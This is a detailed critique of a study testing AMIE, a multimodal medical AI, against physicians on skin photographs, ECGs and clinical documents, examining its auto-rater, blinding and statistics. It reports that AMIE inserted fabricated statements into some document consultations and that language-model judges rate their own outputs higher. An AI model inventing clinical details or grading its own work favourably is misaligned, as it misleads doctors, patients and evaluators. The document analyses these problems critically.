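| Share with a fabricated statement | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.00 → 0.01 |

The program improved diagnostic accuracy in every comparison. Top-1 accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points. The largest gain was in top-10 accuracy on ECGs, which rose from 46% to 61%. Even with the program, AMIE's first diagnosis was wrong in 72% of the ECG cases.

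The scores for information gathering hardly moved, which is odd for a program meant to make AMIE ask better questions. The auto-rater may give almost any competent interview a 4. Or the questions may not have improved much, and AMIE may have gained because the program made it reconsider the same facts several times. The second explanation would fit Tu and colleagues' result for the text-only AMIE, whose advantage also lay in its conclusions rather than its interviews. Because the full version also makes more calls to the model for each reply, the ablation cannot show whether these particular phases matter or whether any extra checking would have worked as well.

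The plan scores for ECGs are also hard to interpret. AMIE's plans for these cases scored 3.64 out of 5, even though it usually put the wrong condition first. Many heart conditions may call for the same next step, such as a prompt visit to a cardiologist, or the auto-rater may be lenient.

On documents, the share of consultations with a fabricated statement rose from zero to 4%. Saab and colleagues call the rates negligible and write in a caption that the program "consistently improves performance across metrics and datasets", which isn't true of this measure. The table gives no case counts, so the 4% may represent only a few conversations, but the increase came in the cases where AMIE's diagnoses were most accurate. A doctor reading the notes would have little reason to suspect an invented detail when the diagnosis is correct.

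### Changing the model and the patients

The team used the same simulator to test whether medical training would improve the base model. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.0 Flash by training it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. In part of this training, the model learned to predict the doctor's next message in simulated consultations. The rest of the training used the SCIN, ECG-QA and ClinicalDoc-QA datasets.

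Fine-tuning significantly improved top-3 accuracy on ECGs, but not on skin photographs or documents. According to the preprint's text, management plans got worse after fine-tuning for skin and ECG cases, but the caption of the accompanying chart reports improvements for ECG and document cases and modest gains for skin. The caption is probably wrong, because the preprint's discussion section agrees with the text and the team kept the standard model.

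The mixed result is not surprising given the training material. Gemini generated the simulated consultations itself, and a model can learn little medicine by imitating its own output. ECG-QA contained many answers based on cardiologists' labels, and ECG reading was Gemini's weakest area. Ahammad and colleagues' results with trained networks also suggest that specific training works well for ECG reading.

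Another experiment tested whether AMIE coped with different kinds of patient. A language model rewrote the scenarios in three ways while keeping the medical facts the same:

- It gave patients different personalities, using high or low levels of five standard traits, so that some were talkative, anxious or disagreeable.
- It changed demographic details such as sex and race, and a further model filtered out combinations that did not fit the illness.
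- It reworded symptoms or added minor details to the history or the timeline.

None of these changes significantly reduced AMIE's accuracy or its scores for information gathering and management plans, and fabricated statements stayed rare. This is mildly reassuring, but anxious patients simulated by a language model are probably more orderly than real ones. The demographic changes altered only text, so the experiment did not test whether AMIE can recognise the same rash on darker skin. It also did not include patients with low English literacy, with whom the text-only AMIE had been less accurate.

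Saab and Freyberg also used the simulator to compare AMIE's base model with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. They report that with the newer model, top-3 accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.65 and the score for management plans rose from 0.77 to 0.86, on a scale that runs up to 1. Both gains were statistically significant. Information gathering stayed at 0.81, and 99% of consultations were free of fabricated statements with either model. A better base model, like the control program, therefore seems to improve the conclusions without visibly changing the interview. They stress that physicians would have to confirm the improvement.

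### One model in every role

Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the scenarios, generated both sides of the conversation and scored the outcome. A Gemini patient is probably easy for a Gemini doctor, because both rely on the same learned patterns of how someone with a given illness talks. Researchers can reduce this problem by using another company's model for the patient. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) ran simulated consultations with a Mistral model as every patient and models from four other developers as the doctors.

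The ECG cases have a more specific flaw. Gemini invented symptoms to match each label, so the symptoms could reveal the label. If the label was a heart attack, the patient would probably report crushing chest pain, and AMIE could reach the right diagnosis without looking at the tracing. Real patients with the same ECG have much more varied symptoms, and some have no pain. This flaw should inflate AMIE's ECG scores, but they were still the lowest of all, perhaps because many ECG labels describe electrical faults that cause vague symptoms or none. Some of the gain from 0.20 to 0.28 may reflect better use of the invented history rather than the ECG.

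*ECG Mirage* (Liang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes a test that could settle this. The test keeps the text about the patient fixed and runs a model with the patient's own ECG, with the ECG of a patient who had a different outcome, and with no ECG. If the model does just as well with someone else's ECG, its accuracy does not depend on reading the right one. Saab and colleagues compared full consultations with images alone, but that comparison removes the conversation and keeps the ECG.

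The scoring raises another concern, since language models tend to favour their own writing. *Play Favorites* (2025) presents statistical evidence that they give higher scores both to their own answers and to those of related models. A model may also score its own answers highly because they are better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a trusted reference score from the score a model gives itself. The effect also varies widely. In *UDA* (2025), models' ratings of their own answers to one set of questions ranged from 38% below other judges' ratings to 90% above them.

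Ansari and colleagues' experiment comes closest to AMIE's situation. Eight models, two of them from Google, each played the doctor in 200 simulated consultations. All eight then ranked the eight conversations for each case without knowing which model had produced them. For each conversation, the researchers calculated:

Answer Rank Bias = (average rank from the other seven models) − (rank from the model that produced it)

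Rank 1 is best, so a positive number means a model ranked its own conversation higher than the others did. The quality of the conversation cancels out because every model is ranking the same one. The average bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 places, depending on how much of the conversation the models saw. For the two Gemini models it was about 0.75. When scoring complete conversations from 0 to 5, the Gemini models also gave their own 0.25 and 0.63 points more than the other judges did. In AMIE's ablation, the differences in information gathering and management plans were at most 0.29. Ansari and colleagues had not finished collecting physicians' ratings, so they could not say which judges were closest to medical opinion.

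This bias is a smaller problem for the ablation than for the absolute scores or comparisons between different models. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the messages in both versions of AMIE, so a bias toward its own style should raise both scores by about the same amount. Saab and Freyberg do not name the model that scored Gemini 2.5 Flash against 2.0 Flash, so it is unclear which of the two any such bias would have favored. Diagnostic accuracy is the measure least exposed to this bias, since the auto-rater only has to look for a known answer in a list.

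A preference for long answers would not cancel out in the same way. In Ansari and colleagues' complete conversations, doubling the length of the doctor's replies was associated with a score about 1.15 points higher. If the control program made AMIE wordier, AMIE could have scored higher without giving a better consultation. Any such effect was probably slight, because AMIE's information-gathering scores changed little.

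Saab and colleagues checked their auto-rater against human judgement. They took consultations that several specialists had rated in Tu and colleagues' 2024 study, and picked two of those specialists at random for each consultation. They then measured how often the auto-rater and the second specialist each agreed with the first about which consultations were better. On information gathering, management plans and fabricated statements, the auto-rater agreed with the first specialist about as often as the second specialist did, and clearly more often than chance.

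This supports using the auto-rater to choose between versions of AMIE, which was its main purpose. But the check covered only the order of the scores. An auto-rater that gave two consultations 4.0 and 4.2 would pass even if specialists gave them 2.0 and 3.0. The consultations were text-only, so the check did not test how well the auto-rater judges the handling of a photograph or an ECG. The 2024 version of AMIE ran on PaLM 2, so Gemini 2.0 Flash had written none of the conversations, and the check could not have shown whether it gives its own writing higher scores.

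## How the examination with patient actors was run

In the main study, actors played the patients and specialist doctors did the grading, both of which Gemini had done earlier. Saab and colleagues developed the cases with two organisations that regularly run OSCEs in Canada and India.

### Writing the 105 cases

Each case combined an artifact with a written history for the actor to follow. The cases were split evenly among the three kinds of artifact.

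| | Skin photographs | ECGs | Clinical documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Source | SCIN, real photographs from internet users | PTB-XL, real recordings turned into images | Invented for the study |
| Basis for selection | For each condition, the case with the least confident labels | For each type of finding, the cases with the least certain labels | Conditions common in primary care |
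| Author of the history | Dermatologists | Cardiologists | Internists |
| Reference diagnosis | The photograph's original label | A diagnosis that fits the ECG finding | The condition behind the invented documents |

For the skin cases, the team started with 11 conditions, including melanoma, two other skin cancers, psoriasis and eczema. It then added common, mostly harmless conditions such as skin tags, cysts and acne. The preprint gives the number of additions as 39, which is more than the total number of skin cases, so the figure may be an error or may describe a longer list from which the team chose. For each condition, the team picked a skin type at random so that the photographs would show a range of skin tones.

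The ECG cases covered heart attacks, faults in electrical conduction, enlarged heart chambers, irregular rhythms, and changes in the ST segment and T wave. Some tracings were normal. The documents included results of blood, urine and stool tests and reports from earlier consultations. Internists wrote these documents to include the findings a doctor would need but leave out the diagnosis and treatment plan.

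Saab and colleagues chose ambiguous images so that nobody could solve a case from the picture or the history alone. A doctor could have diagnosed a textbook rash from a sharp photograph alone. The specialists wrote histories that supplied the information missing from the images, and the doctor had to ask the right questions to get it.

This choice raises the risk of wrong labels, because a label is most likely to be wrong where the people who assigned it were least confident. The specialists wrote the histories afterwards to match the labels, and Saab and colleagues acknowledge that the histories may not reflect what happened to the people in the pictures. Suppose a photograph labelled as psoriasis actually shows eczema. The dermatologist would have written a history that suggests psoriasis, and a doctor who read the picture correctly and trusted it over the history would have been marked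 wrong. Such errors would lower the scores of both AMIE and the physicians, but would have a larger effect on whichever relied more on the picture. The document cases avoid this problem because the same specialists invented both the patient and the paperwork.

For about half of the ECG and document cases, the team displayed the image on a computer screen and photographed it with a smartphone. Such photographs can have glare, a tilted angle or a pattern from the screen's pixels, as a patient's own might. The skin photographs already came from phones, and some cases included several angles.

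Including cases with normal artifacts makes the test more realistic, but those patients can still have a condition to diagnose. The man with chest pain had an ECG that AMIE described as normal, and his reference diagnosis was costochondritis, or inflamed rib cartilage, which AMIE suggested to him. Saab and colleagues do not report how many artifacts were normal or how many patients had no disease, so it is hard to tell whether this study tested ruling out disease any better than the text-only study did.

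Because of the selection rules, the 105 cases also do not resemble a normal week in primary care, where fewer than a third of patients would arrive with an ECG and a doctor would see far more eczema than melanoma. The study's percentage of correct diagnoses is therefore a poor estimate of how often AMIE or a physician would be right in practice. The comparison between them is more informative, because both were given the same cases.

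### The physicians, actors and specialists

The study involved 19 board-certified primary care physicians, ten in India and nine in Canada, and 20 patient actors, ten in each country. The physicians had a median of six years of experience after residency (the supervised training that follows medical school), and the middle half had between 3.5 and 11.5 years.

The 18 specialists who graded the consultations came from India and North America and had a median of five years' experience after residency. The middle half had between four and eight years. So they were no more senior than the physicians they graded, but each graded only cases in their own field, with dermatologists scoring the skin cases, cardiologists the ECG cases, and internists the document cases.

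Saab and colleagues describe the actors only as "validated". In the text-only study, Tu and colleagues used medical students, residents and nurse practitioners who had taken part in OSCEs before. The actor in one of the multimodal transcripts seems to have had a similar background. Playing a man with chest pain, the actor told AMIE that the pain was in the "left parasternal region", meaning beside the breastbone, and grew worse on palpating it, which is not how most patients would describe it. The actor may also have copied the phrase from the scenario, which stayed on the screen during the chat. Either way, AMIE received an examination finding in medical language. The actor described the pain to the physician in plainer words.

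Only 19 physicians held consultations, which limits how far the results apply to physicians in general. They held 105 in total, an average of five or six each, so two or three physicians who typed slowly or took the exercise lightly could noticeably lower the group's scores.

The statistical analysis took account of differences between cases but not of differences between physicians. For a yes-or-no rating, the model has this form:

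log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = baseline + scenario effect + AMIE effect

Here *p* is the probability of a favourable rating, and the last term applies only to AMIE's consultations. The scenario effect allows a hard case to lower the scores of both AMIE and the physician, so case difficulty does not distort the comparison. Saab and colleagues used an extended version of the model for five-point scales. Neither version, as they describe it, has a term for the individual physician or specialist. Adding one for the physician would probably have widened the margin of error around AMIE's advantage.

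### One case from start to finish

One scenario, for example, described a 31-year-old woman with smooth bumps on her right forearm. It gave molluscum contagiosum as the reference diagnosis and listed two plausible alternatives.

1. An actor played the woman in two live chats, one with AMIE and one with a physician, in random order. The actor shared photographs by pasting a link into the chat.
2. After each chat, the actor filled in a questionnaire about the consultation.
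3. The physician completed a form with three to ten possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, a management plan and the main findings from the photographs. AMIE generated answers to the same form.
4. Three dermatologists independently scored both consultations, using the transcripts, the completed forms and the scenario with its reference diagnosis.

The physician sent 11 messages, asking for a photograph in the first and suggesting molluscum contagiosum in the eighth. AMIE sent 22, asking for a photograph in the third and naming the condition in the twelfth. Both put the correct diagnosis first on the form, where the physician listed three conditions and AMIE listed ten.

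Repeating this procedure for every case produced the study's totals:

105 cases × 2 chats = 210 consultations

210 consultations × 3 specialists = 630 specialist assessments

The 630 assessments carry less information than 630 independent ones would, because three specialists read the same transcript of each consultation and their scores tend to rise and fall together. Using three specialists makes each consultation's score more reliable, but it does not add cases or physicians.

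The specialists could also see the correct diagnosis while they graded. They needed it to judge the diagnosis and the plan, and examiners in an ordinary OSCE know the answer too. But questioning tends to look better to someone who knows that it led to the right answer, so if AMIE diagnosed more cases correctly, this probably also raised its scores for taking a history and explaining its reasoning.

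### What "randomized" means here

Saab and colleagues call the study randomized because the actors spoke to AMIE and the physician in random order. The order matters because an actor playing a part for the second time may tell the story more fluently, volunteer more details or be tired of it. If AMIE had always gone second, nobody could have told whether a difference in results came from AMIE or from the actor's practice. Random order spreads these effects over AMIE and the physicians across the whole study, although they can still favour one of them in a particular case.

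This is called a crossover design. The same actor played the same case with both AMIE and the physicians, so neither side could get easier cases by luck.

The study was randomized, but it was not a clinical trial. In a randomized clinical trial, researchers randomly assign real patients to treatments and compare what happens to their health. Here, actors played the patients, and none of them was ill, took medicine or returned for follow-up, so there were no effects on health to compare. Saab and colleagues write that AMIE is a research system not intended for clinical use at this stage, and that further studies must examine its safety and its effects on patients' health.

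### How well the blinding worked

The study was blinded in that the actors and specialists were not told which consultations came from AMIE, but they could often have worked it out. For example, when the woman with bumps on her forearm asked for a referral, AMIE replied, "as an AI, I'm not able to provide referrals". The actor read this during the chat, and the three dermatologists could read it in the transcript.

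The other published conversations also contain strong clues to which participant was the AI. AMIE told the woman with fatigue that it could not prescribe medication, while the physician in the same case promised to fax a prescription to her pharmacy. AMIE never told the man with chest pain that it was an AI, but it wrote in polished paragraphs and bulleted lists, while the physician's messages had irregular spacing, missing punctuation and several questions run together. In all three cases, a reader who knew that one of the two was an AI would have had little trouble telling which.

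The text-only study had a rule against revealing who was human. Saab and colleagues do not mention such a rule for the multimodal study, but if there was one, AMIE broke it.

The specialists also had many chances to learn AMIE's style. Each made 35 assessments on average and scored both consultations for a given case. After a few pairs, the difference between short, informal messages and long, orderly ones would have been hard to miss. The actors held ten or eleven chats each on average, about half of them with AMIE.

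Saab and colleagues acknowledge that differences in style could reveal the AI and that this is difficult to control fully. They don't report testing the blinding, which they could have done by asking each specialist, after scoring, to guess which consultation was AMIE's. If the guesses had been right about half the time, the blinding would have held. They could also have rewritten all the transcripts in one neutral style before grading, but this would have removed some of what the specialists had to judge, such as clarity and warmth.

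The failure of blinding may have helped either AMIE or the physicians. Specialists might have marked AMIE up or down depending on their view of AI, and actors who realised that the "doctor" was a machine might have been impressed by its politeness or found it hollow. Guessing who wrote a list of diagnoses has little effect on judging whether it includes the correct one, but it could change ratings of empathy or trust a good deal. AMIE's lead on those ratings is therefore less secure than its lead in diagnosis.

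### The physicians' working conditions

The physicians could not physically examine the patients, and all three published transcripts show them trying to make up for it. One physician asked the woman with fatigue about her thyroid examination and tendon reflexes, and she said she didn't know. Another asked the man with chest pain for his blood pressure, pulse, oxygen level and temperature. He did not provide them, and when the physician asked again for his blood pressure, he said he could not check it. The physician who saw the photographs of the forearm wanted a better look at the bumps before being certain. In a clinic, each physician could have got the missing information within minutes.

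Neither AMIE nor the physicians could physically examine the patient actors. But physicians train and work with physical examinations, and their habits of reasoning depend on them, while the Google team built AMIE for consultations without one. Saab and Freyberg acknowledge that the setting was unfamiliar to the physicians.

Chat also calls for a different way of writing. Tu and colleagues point out that doctors mostly use text for limited tasks, such as renewing a prescription or passing on a test result, and often not in real time. Short answers are normal there. When the woman with fatigue asked whether her blood results showed the problem, the physician replied only that her TSH was high and her T3 and T4 were low. This was correct and might have been enough in a follow-up message to a patient who already knew the diagnosis, but it was a poor explanation for someone hearing about the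 condition for the first time. The study cannot show how much such replies reflect the physician's skill and how much they reflect the use of chat.

People also type more slowly than a language model generates text. AMIE could add a summary, an expression of sympathy and a list of next steps to a message in almost no extra time, but a physician had to type every word while the patient waited.

Practice may have made a difference too. The physicians in the text-only study had two pilot sessions to get used to the chat window. Tu and colleagues say this was not a formal training programme, and that physicians might have performed differently after one. Saab and colleagues do not describe any preparation for the physicians in the multimodal study, but the team had developed AMIE on simulated cases from the same sources as the examination. The examination took its skin photographs and ECGs from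 the parts of SCIN and PTB-XL reserved for testing, so the images were similar to those used in development but not the same. Because the collections are public, Gemini could still have seen some of the test images in its original training.

AMIE's web search gave it a further advantage in the management plan. The physicians lacked their usual tools. Saab and colleagues do not say whether the physicians could look anything up while completing their forms, as a doctor unsure about a dose or a follow-up interval normally would.

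Saab and colleagues defend the chat format on the grounds that messaging apps are already used in medicine. Tu and colleagues also chose it because people mostly use language models by typing to them. These are good reasons to test AMIE in a chat and to compare it with physicians there, since some patients have no other way to reach a doctor. But they do not make chat a fair test of how good a physician is. Saab and colleagues accept that the format may have held the physicians back compared with a video call.

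### Doubts about the comparison group

The peer reviews of a sister study raise the question of whether the physicians behaved as they would with real patients. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Liévin and colleagues, 2026) compared another version of AMIE with 21 physicians from India and Canada, also using actors and text chat. One referee, a physician, read some of the physicians' conversations and found the first, a case of rheumatoid arthritis, highly questionable. The referee wrote that the physician had jumped to a conclusion without asking further questions. Other physicians to whom the referee showed the example were also concerned. The referee thought the physician's behaviour in a second case was much more normal.

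These comments concern different consultations, and one poor conversation does not show that the physicians as a group were careless. The same referee also tried AMIE, described it as slow, and compared its questions to those of a medical student. But the two studies had a similar format and recruited physicians in the same two countries, so the multimodal study could have the same weakness. If some physicians treated the chats as an exercise to get through, AMIE's lead would partly reflect their lack of effort.

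Another referee asked whether it was fair to judge physicians from India and Canada against British guidelines. A similar problem could arise in the multimodal study, because Saab and colleagues mention matching their specialists to cases only by medical field, while Tu and colleagues also matched theirs by region. The physician who saw the man with chest pain told him to take "Ecosprin", an Indian brand of aspirin that an Indian cardiologist would recognise but a North American one might not.

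Outside doctors could settle some of these doubts by reading the conversations. The first referee of the sister study called for the release of all its conversations, since the patients were fictional and had no privacy to protect. The multimodal study published full transcripts of only three cases, all of which AMIE diagnosed correctly.

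## Who diagnosed more accurately

AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses contained the right answer more often than the physicians' lists did. Saab and colleagues found AMIE ahead whether they counted only the first entry on each list, the first ten, or any number in between. The overall difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001), so a gap this large would be very unlikely if AMIE and the physicians were equally accurate. The preprint plots these results but gives no percentages in its text.

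When the team analyzed each kind of artifact separately, AMIE's lead was statistically significant for clinical documents but not for ECGs or skin photographs.

### Scoring the lists

Top-*k* accuracy is the share of the 105 cases in which one of the first *k* diagnoses listed matches the reference diagnosis. It cannot fall as *k* grows, because the first four diagnoses include the first three.

In the text-only study, specialists compared each entry in a diagnosis list with the reference diagnosis, and Tu and colleagues counted it as a match if the specialist called it identical, very close or closely related. In the multimodal study, an auto-rater made the comparison. Saab and colleagues describe its rules only for the simulated consultations, where it accepted synonyms and gave each list a yes or no at each *k*.

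A simple text search would not have been enough to grade the diagnoses. In the published forms, one physician wrote "primary hypothyroidism" where the reference diagnosis was hypothyroidism (an underactive thyroid), and another misspelled costochondritis. A fair grader would accept both. Subclinical hypothyroidism, a milder form that was second on both lists in the thyroid case, is harder to grade. If a list had included only the milder form, a strict grader would have marked it wrong, but a lenient one might have accepted it. Lenient grading also favours long lists, which have more entries that could be nearly right. Tu and colleagues repeated their comparison with several definitions of a match, and AMIE stayed ahead. Saab and colleagues do not report a similar check.

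The study did not compare the auto-rater with specialists on matching diagnoses. Earlier studies suggest that language models do this reasonably well. When Tu and colleagues replaced their specialists with a language model, the accuracy figures changed only slightly. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) also reports broadly comparable results from human and automated scoring. Deciding whether two names refer to the same disease is a much narrower task than judging a consultation, so the auto-rater is probably not the main weakness of the accuracy result.

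### The measure applied to three cases

Saab and colleagues published the diagnosis lists for three cases, each with one consultation by AMIE and one by a physician.

| Reference diagnosis | Position on AMIE's list | Position on the physician's list |
|---|---|---|
| Molluscum contagiosum | 1st of 10 | 1st of 3 |
| Hypothyroidism | 1st of 10 | 1st of 3 |
| Costochondritis | 1st of 10 | 4th of 5 |

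For these three cases alone, AMIE's top-1 accuracy is 100% (3 of 3) and the physicians' is 67% (2 of 3). The figures are the same at *k* = 2 and *k* = 3 because one physician ranked the correct diagnosis, costochondritis, fourth. At *k* = 4, both sides have 100%.

These percentages illustrate the arithmetic and nothing more, since Saab and colleagues chose cases in which AMIE's first diagnosis was correct.

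### The advantage of a longer list

The form allowed up to ten conditions, and wrong entries carried no penalty. AMIE listed ten conditions in each published case, while the physicians listed at most five, much as in the text-only study.

A list's score stops rising with *k* once the list ends, so a physician who lists three conditions has three chances to be right at *k* = 10, while AMIE has ten. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 29% of a set of difficult cases and somewhere in its top ten in 59%, which gives an idea of how much the extra places can raise a score.

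The fairest comparisons are at *k* = 1, 2 and 3, because everyone had to list at least three conditions. AMIE led at all three. At the other seven values of *k*, some of its lead may reflect longer lists. Saab and colleagues note that neither AMIE nor the physicians always listed ten conditions, but they do not give average list lengths or correct for the difference. They could have corrected for it by cutting each of AMIE's lists to the length of the physician's list for the same case.

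A long list can remind a doctor who reads it later of unlikely but dangerous conditions, such as the blood clot and the torn aorta on AMIE's list for the man with chest pain. Other entries look like padding. AMIE's ninth suggestion for the woman with bumps on her forearm was a pilar cyst, which usually grows on the scalp. Top-*k* accuracy doesn't penalize wrong entries of either kind, but in a clinic each could lead to a test that the patient does not need.

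### What the statistical test allows for

To test the overall difference, Saab and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, a type of regression that allows for groups of related results, here the two consultations on each case. It is their model for yes-or-no ratings with a term for *k* added:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = baseline + scenario effect + AMIE effect + effect of *k*

Here *p* is the probability that the correct diagnosis is among the first *k* entries. The effect of *k* can only increase as *k* increases, but the size of the increase can vary from one value of *k* to the next.

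The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. As an invented example, suppose physicians have a 60% chance of being right on a typical case, or odds of 1.5 to 1. An AMIE effect of 1 would multiply those odds by about 2.7, giving roughly 4.1 to 1, or an 80% chance. The p-value is for the hypothesis that the AMIE effect is zero.

As Saab and colleagues describe it, the statistical model has a single AMIE effect for all ten values of *k*, so the reported p-value combines the fair comparisons at the top of the list with those in which AMIE had more chances to be right. It does not show that AMIE's first diagnosis was significantly better, and the preprint reports no separate test of that. Tu and colleagues tested each *k* separately for the text-only AMIE and found a significant lead at all ten.

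The model also seems to count the same evidence several times. With ten values of *k*, the 210 lists yield 2,100 yes-or-no results, but the ten results from each list all follow from one number, the position of the correct diagnosis. In the chest-pain case, the physician's list gives three wrong answers followed by seven right ones because costochondritis was fourth. The scenario effect accounts for the similarity between AMIE's and the physician's results on the same case, but not for the much closer link among the ten results from one list. Treating those ten results as independent usually makes the p-value too small.

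Like the model for ratings, this one has no term for differences between physicians, each of whom held five or six consultations. Results from the same physician probably resemble each other, and statisticians often estimate the effect of such clustering as follows:

effective number of cases = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of consultations, *m* is the average number per physician, and *ρ* is the share of the variation that comes from differences between physicians. Nobody has published *ρ* for this study. If it were 0.1, the 105 physician consultations would provide about as much information as 72 consultations that were each done by a different physician.

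These problems don't suggest that AMIE was less accurate than the physicians. It led at every *k*, including those where list length could not have helped, and its text-only predecessor had done the same with different cases. But the evidence is weaker than "p < 0.001" implies, particularly for the claim most readers will care about, that AMIE's first answer was right more often.

### Documents, tracings and photographs

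AMIE and the physicians were both more accurate on clinical documents than on ECGs or skin photographs (p < 0.001). This is unsurprising, since blood reports list the normal range beside each value.

Saab and colleagues suggest that AMIE's lead was significant only for documents because each group of cases was small. Small groups do make a real difference hard to detect, as a simple sign test of the first diagnoses illustrates. The test ignores cases where AMIE and the physician are both right or both wrong. If the physician alone were right in two of 35 cases, AMIE alone would have to be right in ten for the difference to reach p < 0.05, a gap of 23 percentage points. If the physicians alone were right in six of all 105 cases, AMIE alone would have to be right in 17, a gap of only about 10 points.

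In a later study, Nagda and colleagues report that the video version of AMIE put the correct diagnosis first in 91% of 100 cases, compared with 77% for physicians. Even this 14-point gap was only just significant (p = 0.039). AMIE included the correct diagnosis in its first three entries in 98% of cases, compared with 90% for physicians, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.179). The system, cases and physicians were all different, so these percentages can't be applied to the multimodal study. They show, however, that a study of 35 cases could easily miss a sizeable lead.

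But sample size cannot explain why documents differed from the other two, since Saab and colleagues used 35 cases of each kind. AMIE's advantage may really have been larger for documents, or wrong labels among the deliberately ambiguous photographs and ECGs may have reduced its measured advantage on those cases. Suppose AMIE would score 80% and the physicians 60% if every label were right. If a fifth of the labels were wrong and no diagnosis matched a wrong label, the scores would fall to 64% and 48%, and the gap would shrink from 20 points to 16.

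The results by artifact type cannot distinguish between these explanations. They also do not show that AMIE's lead was larger for documents, because one result can be statistically significant and another not when the underlying gaps are similar. Showing a larger lead would require a direct comparison of the gaps, and Saab and colleagues do not report one.

The evidence that AMIE diagnosed more accurately is therefore strongest for documents. This is consistent with the tests with simulated patients, in which AMIE did best on documents and worst on ECGs. For photographs and tracings, the study gives some evidence that AMIE was at least as accurate as the physicians, but not enough to conclude that it was more accurate.

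### The man with chest pain

AMIE and the physician disagreed in only one of the published transcripts, the ECG case. The patient was a 39-year-old man who had had pain in the left side of his chest for about a week. The scenario's reference diagnosis was costochondritis. Plausible alternatives included angina (chest pain from poor blood supply to the heart) and inflammation around the heart or lungs.

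The actor gave AMIE and the physician noticeably different accounts:

| | Account to AMIE | Account to the physician |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the pain | 8 out of 10 | 6 out of 10 |
| Deep breaths | Make it worse | Make it worse |
| Pressing on the spot | Makes it worse | Not mentioned |
| Difficulty breathing | None | Some |
| Sweating | Not mentioned | A little |
| Recent cough | Lasted two weeks, ended ten days ago | Not mentioned |

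The symptoms the man described to AMIE suggested a problem with his ribs. Pain that increases when someone presses on the chest is typical of costochondritis, and two weeks of coughing can strain the chest wall. AMIE asked about shortness of breath, which the man denied, but never asked about sweating. It read his ECG as normal and considered costochondritis or a muscle strain more likely than a heart problem.

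The man gave the physician a more alarming account. Chest pain with sweating and breathlessness can mean a heart attack, and the physician had asked about both symptoms in one long message that also covered nausea, dizziness and pain spreading to the jaw or arms. On the ECG, the physician noted enlarged T waves in leads V1 to V5, five of the six chest leads. Tall T waves can be an early sign of a heart attack, but healthy people can have them too. The physician suspected angina or a heart attack and told the man to go to the emergency department, where staff would repeat the ECG and could test his blood for signs of heart damage. The physician also told him to take aspirin and a sedative. On the form, the physician listed heart attack first, then pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart), acid reflux, costochondritis and pneumonia.

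The physician was partly responsible for the difference, having never asked whether the chest was tender or whether the man had been ill recently. Either question might have brought up the clues that AMIE received. The actor told AMIE about the tenderness without being asked, when he described the pain in his second message. He also contradicted himself on breathlessness, saying yes only to the physician although both asked about it. Using the same actor and scenario for both consultations was meant to make the comparison fair, but here the actor's answers made the case harder for the physician.

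It is also uncertain who read the ECG correctly, because Saab and colleagues do not publish the tracing's original label. The label was probably "normal", since the patient's history had to fit the ECG and costochondritis does not affect the heart's electrical activity. But even the normal tracings were chosen for their ambiguity, and a careful reader could have had doubts about this one. Even if AMIE's reading was right, it is weak evidence of skill, because Ahammad and colleagues found that a newer Gemini model missed most abnormal ECGs. A model that tends to call tracings normal will usually be right about normal ones.

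Tu and colleagues' experiment, in which the text-only AMIE worked from the physicians' transcripts, suggests a way to test whether AMIE reasoned better here or only got better information from the patients. If AMIE had read about the breathlessness and sweating but not the tenderness, it might well have put a heart attack first too. Tu and colleagues also cut conversations short at various points and found that AMIE's top-3 accuracy levelled off within the first ten turns, whether AMIE or a physician had asked the questions. Both had usually collected enough information by then. Saab and colleagues do not report repeating either test with multimodal AMIE.

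### Missed emergencies and false alarms

Top-1 accuracy counts the physician's answer as an error, just as it would count mistaking a heart attack for costochondritis (inflamed rib cartilage), although the second mistake is far more dangerous for the patient. A man having a heart attack may die if he stays at home, while a man with costochondritis who goes to the emergency department loses several hours, has some tests and probably gets a fright.

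A doctor who takes this into account should sometimes act on a diagnosis that is probably wrong. If *p* is the probability of an emergency, sending the patient to hospital is the better choice when

*p* × (harm of a missed emergency) > (1 − *p*) × (harm of a false alarm)

If a missed heart attack is 50 times as harmful as an unnecessary hospital visit, the doctor should send in anyone with more than about a 2% chance of a heart attack. Given what the man told the physician, his risk could easily have been higher than that. The form asked for conditions in order of likelihood, so a physician who thought costochondritis more likely should still have put it first. But doctors often think first about the conditions they must not miss, and some physicians may have listed those first, which would have lowered their top-1 scores without making their patients less safe.

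False alarms also cause problems. A service that sent every patient with chest pain to hospital would crowd emergency departments, and much of the value of a good diagnosis is that it spares people unnecessary trips. A fuller assessment would also report what share of true emergencies AMIE and the physicians each sent for urgent care, and what share of other patients each sent unnecessarily. Saab and colleagues had specialists rate the management plans, but they do not break down diagnostic accuracy by how dangerous the condition was, so a missed melanoma counts the same as a missed skin tag.

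The measure can also give credit for a diagnosis that would not have helped the patient. AMIE's report on the man with chest pain listed acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks, in ninth place. If he had been having a heart attack, the list would have counted as correct at *k* = 9 and *k* = 10. But in the chat, AMIE had told him to schedule an appointment "soon" and had not mentioned any symptoms for which he should go to hospital sooner.

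## How much the images and documents contributed

AMIE's diagnosis lists may have been more accurate than the physicians' because it read the artifacts better, took a better history, or drew better conclusions from the same information. Saab and colleagues write that one of their analyses confirms that AMIE's lead "stemmed from utilizing image-based diagnostic information" and not only from text. Their evidence makes this plausible, but they did not run the test that could confirm it, which is to give AMIE the same cases without the artifacts.

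Saab and colleagues base part of their argument on the design of the cases, which specialists wrote with the aim that neither the history nor the artifact would be enough alone. The paper does not report any check of whether the specialists succeeded. Saab and colleagues could have shown a few doctors only the written histories and counted how many diagnoses those doctors got right.

### Accuracy with good and poor artifacts

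To look for signs that the images and documents mattered, Saab and colleagues grouped the consultations by three of the specialists' ratings and compared top-3 accuracy between the groups.

| Specialist's judgement | Accuracy | AMIE compared with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| The artifact was of low quality | Lower for both | AMIE's drop was significantly smaller |
| The doctor or AMIE used the artifact appropriately | Higher for both | Similar gains |
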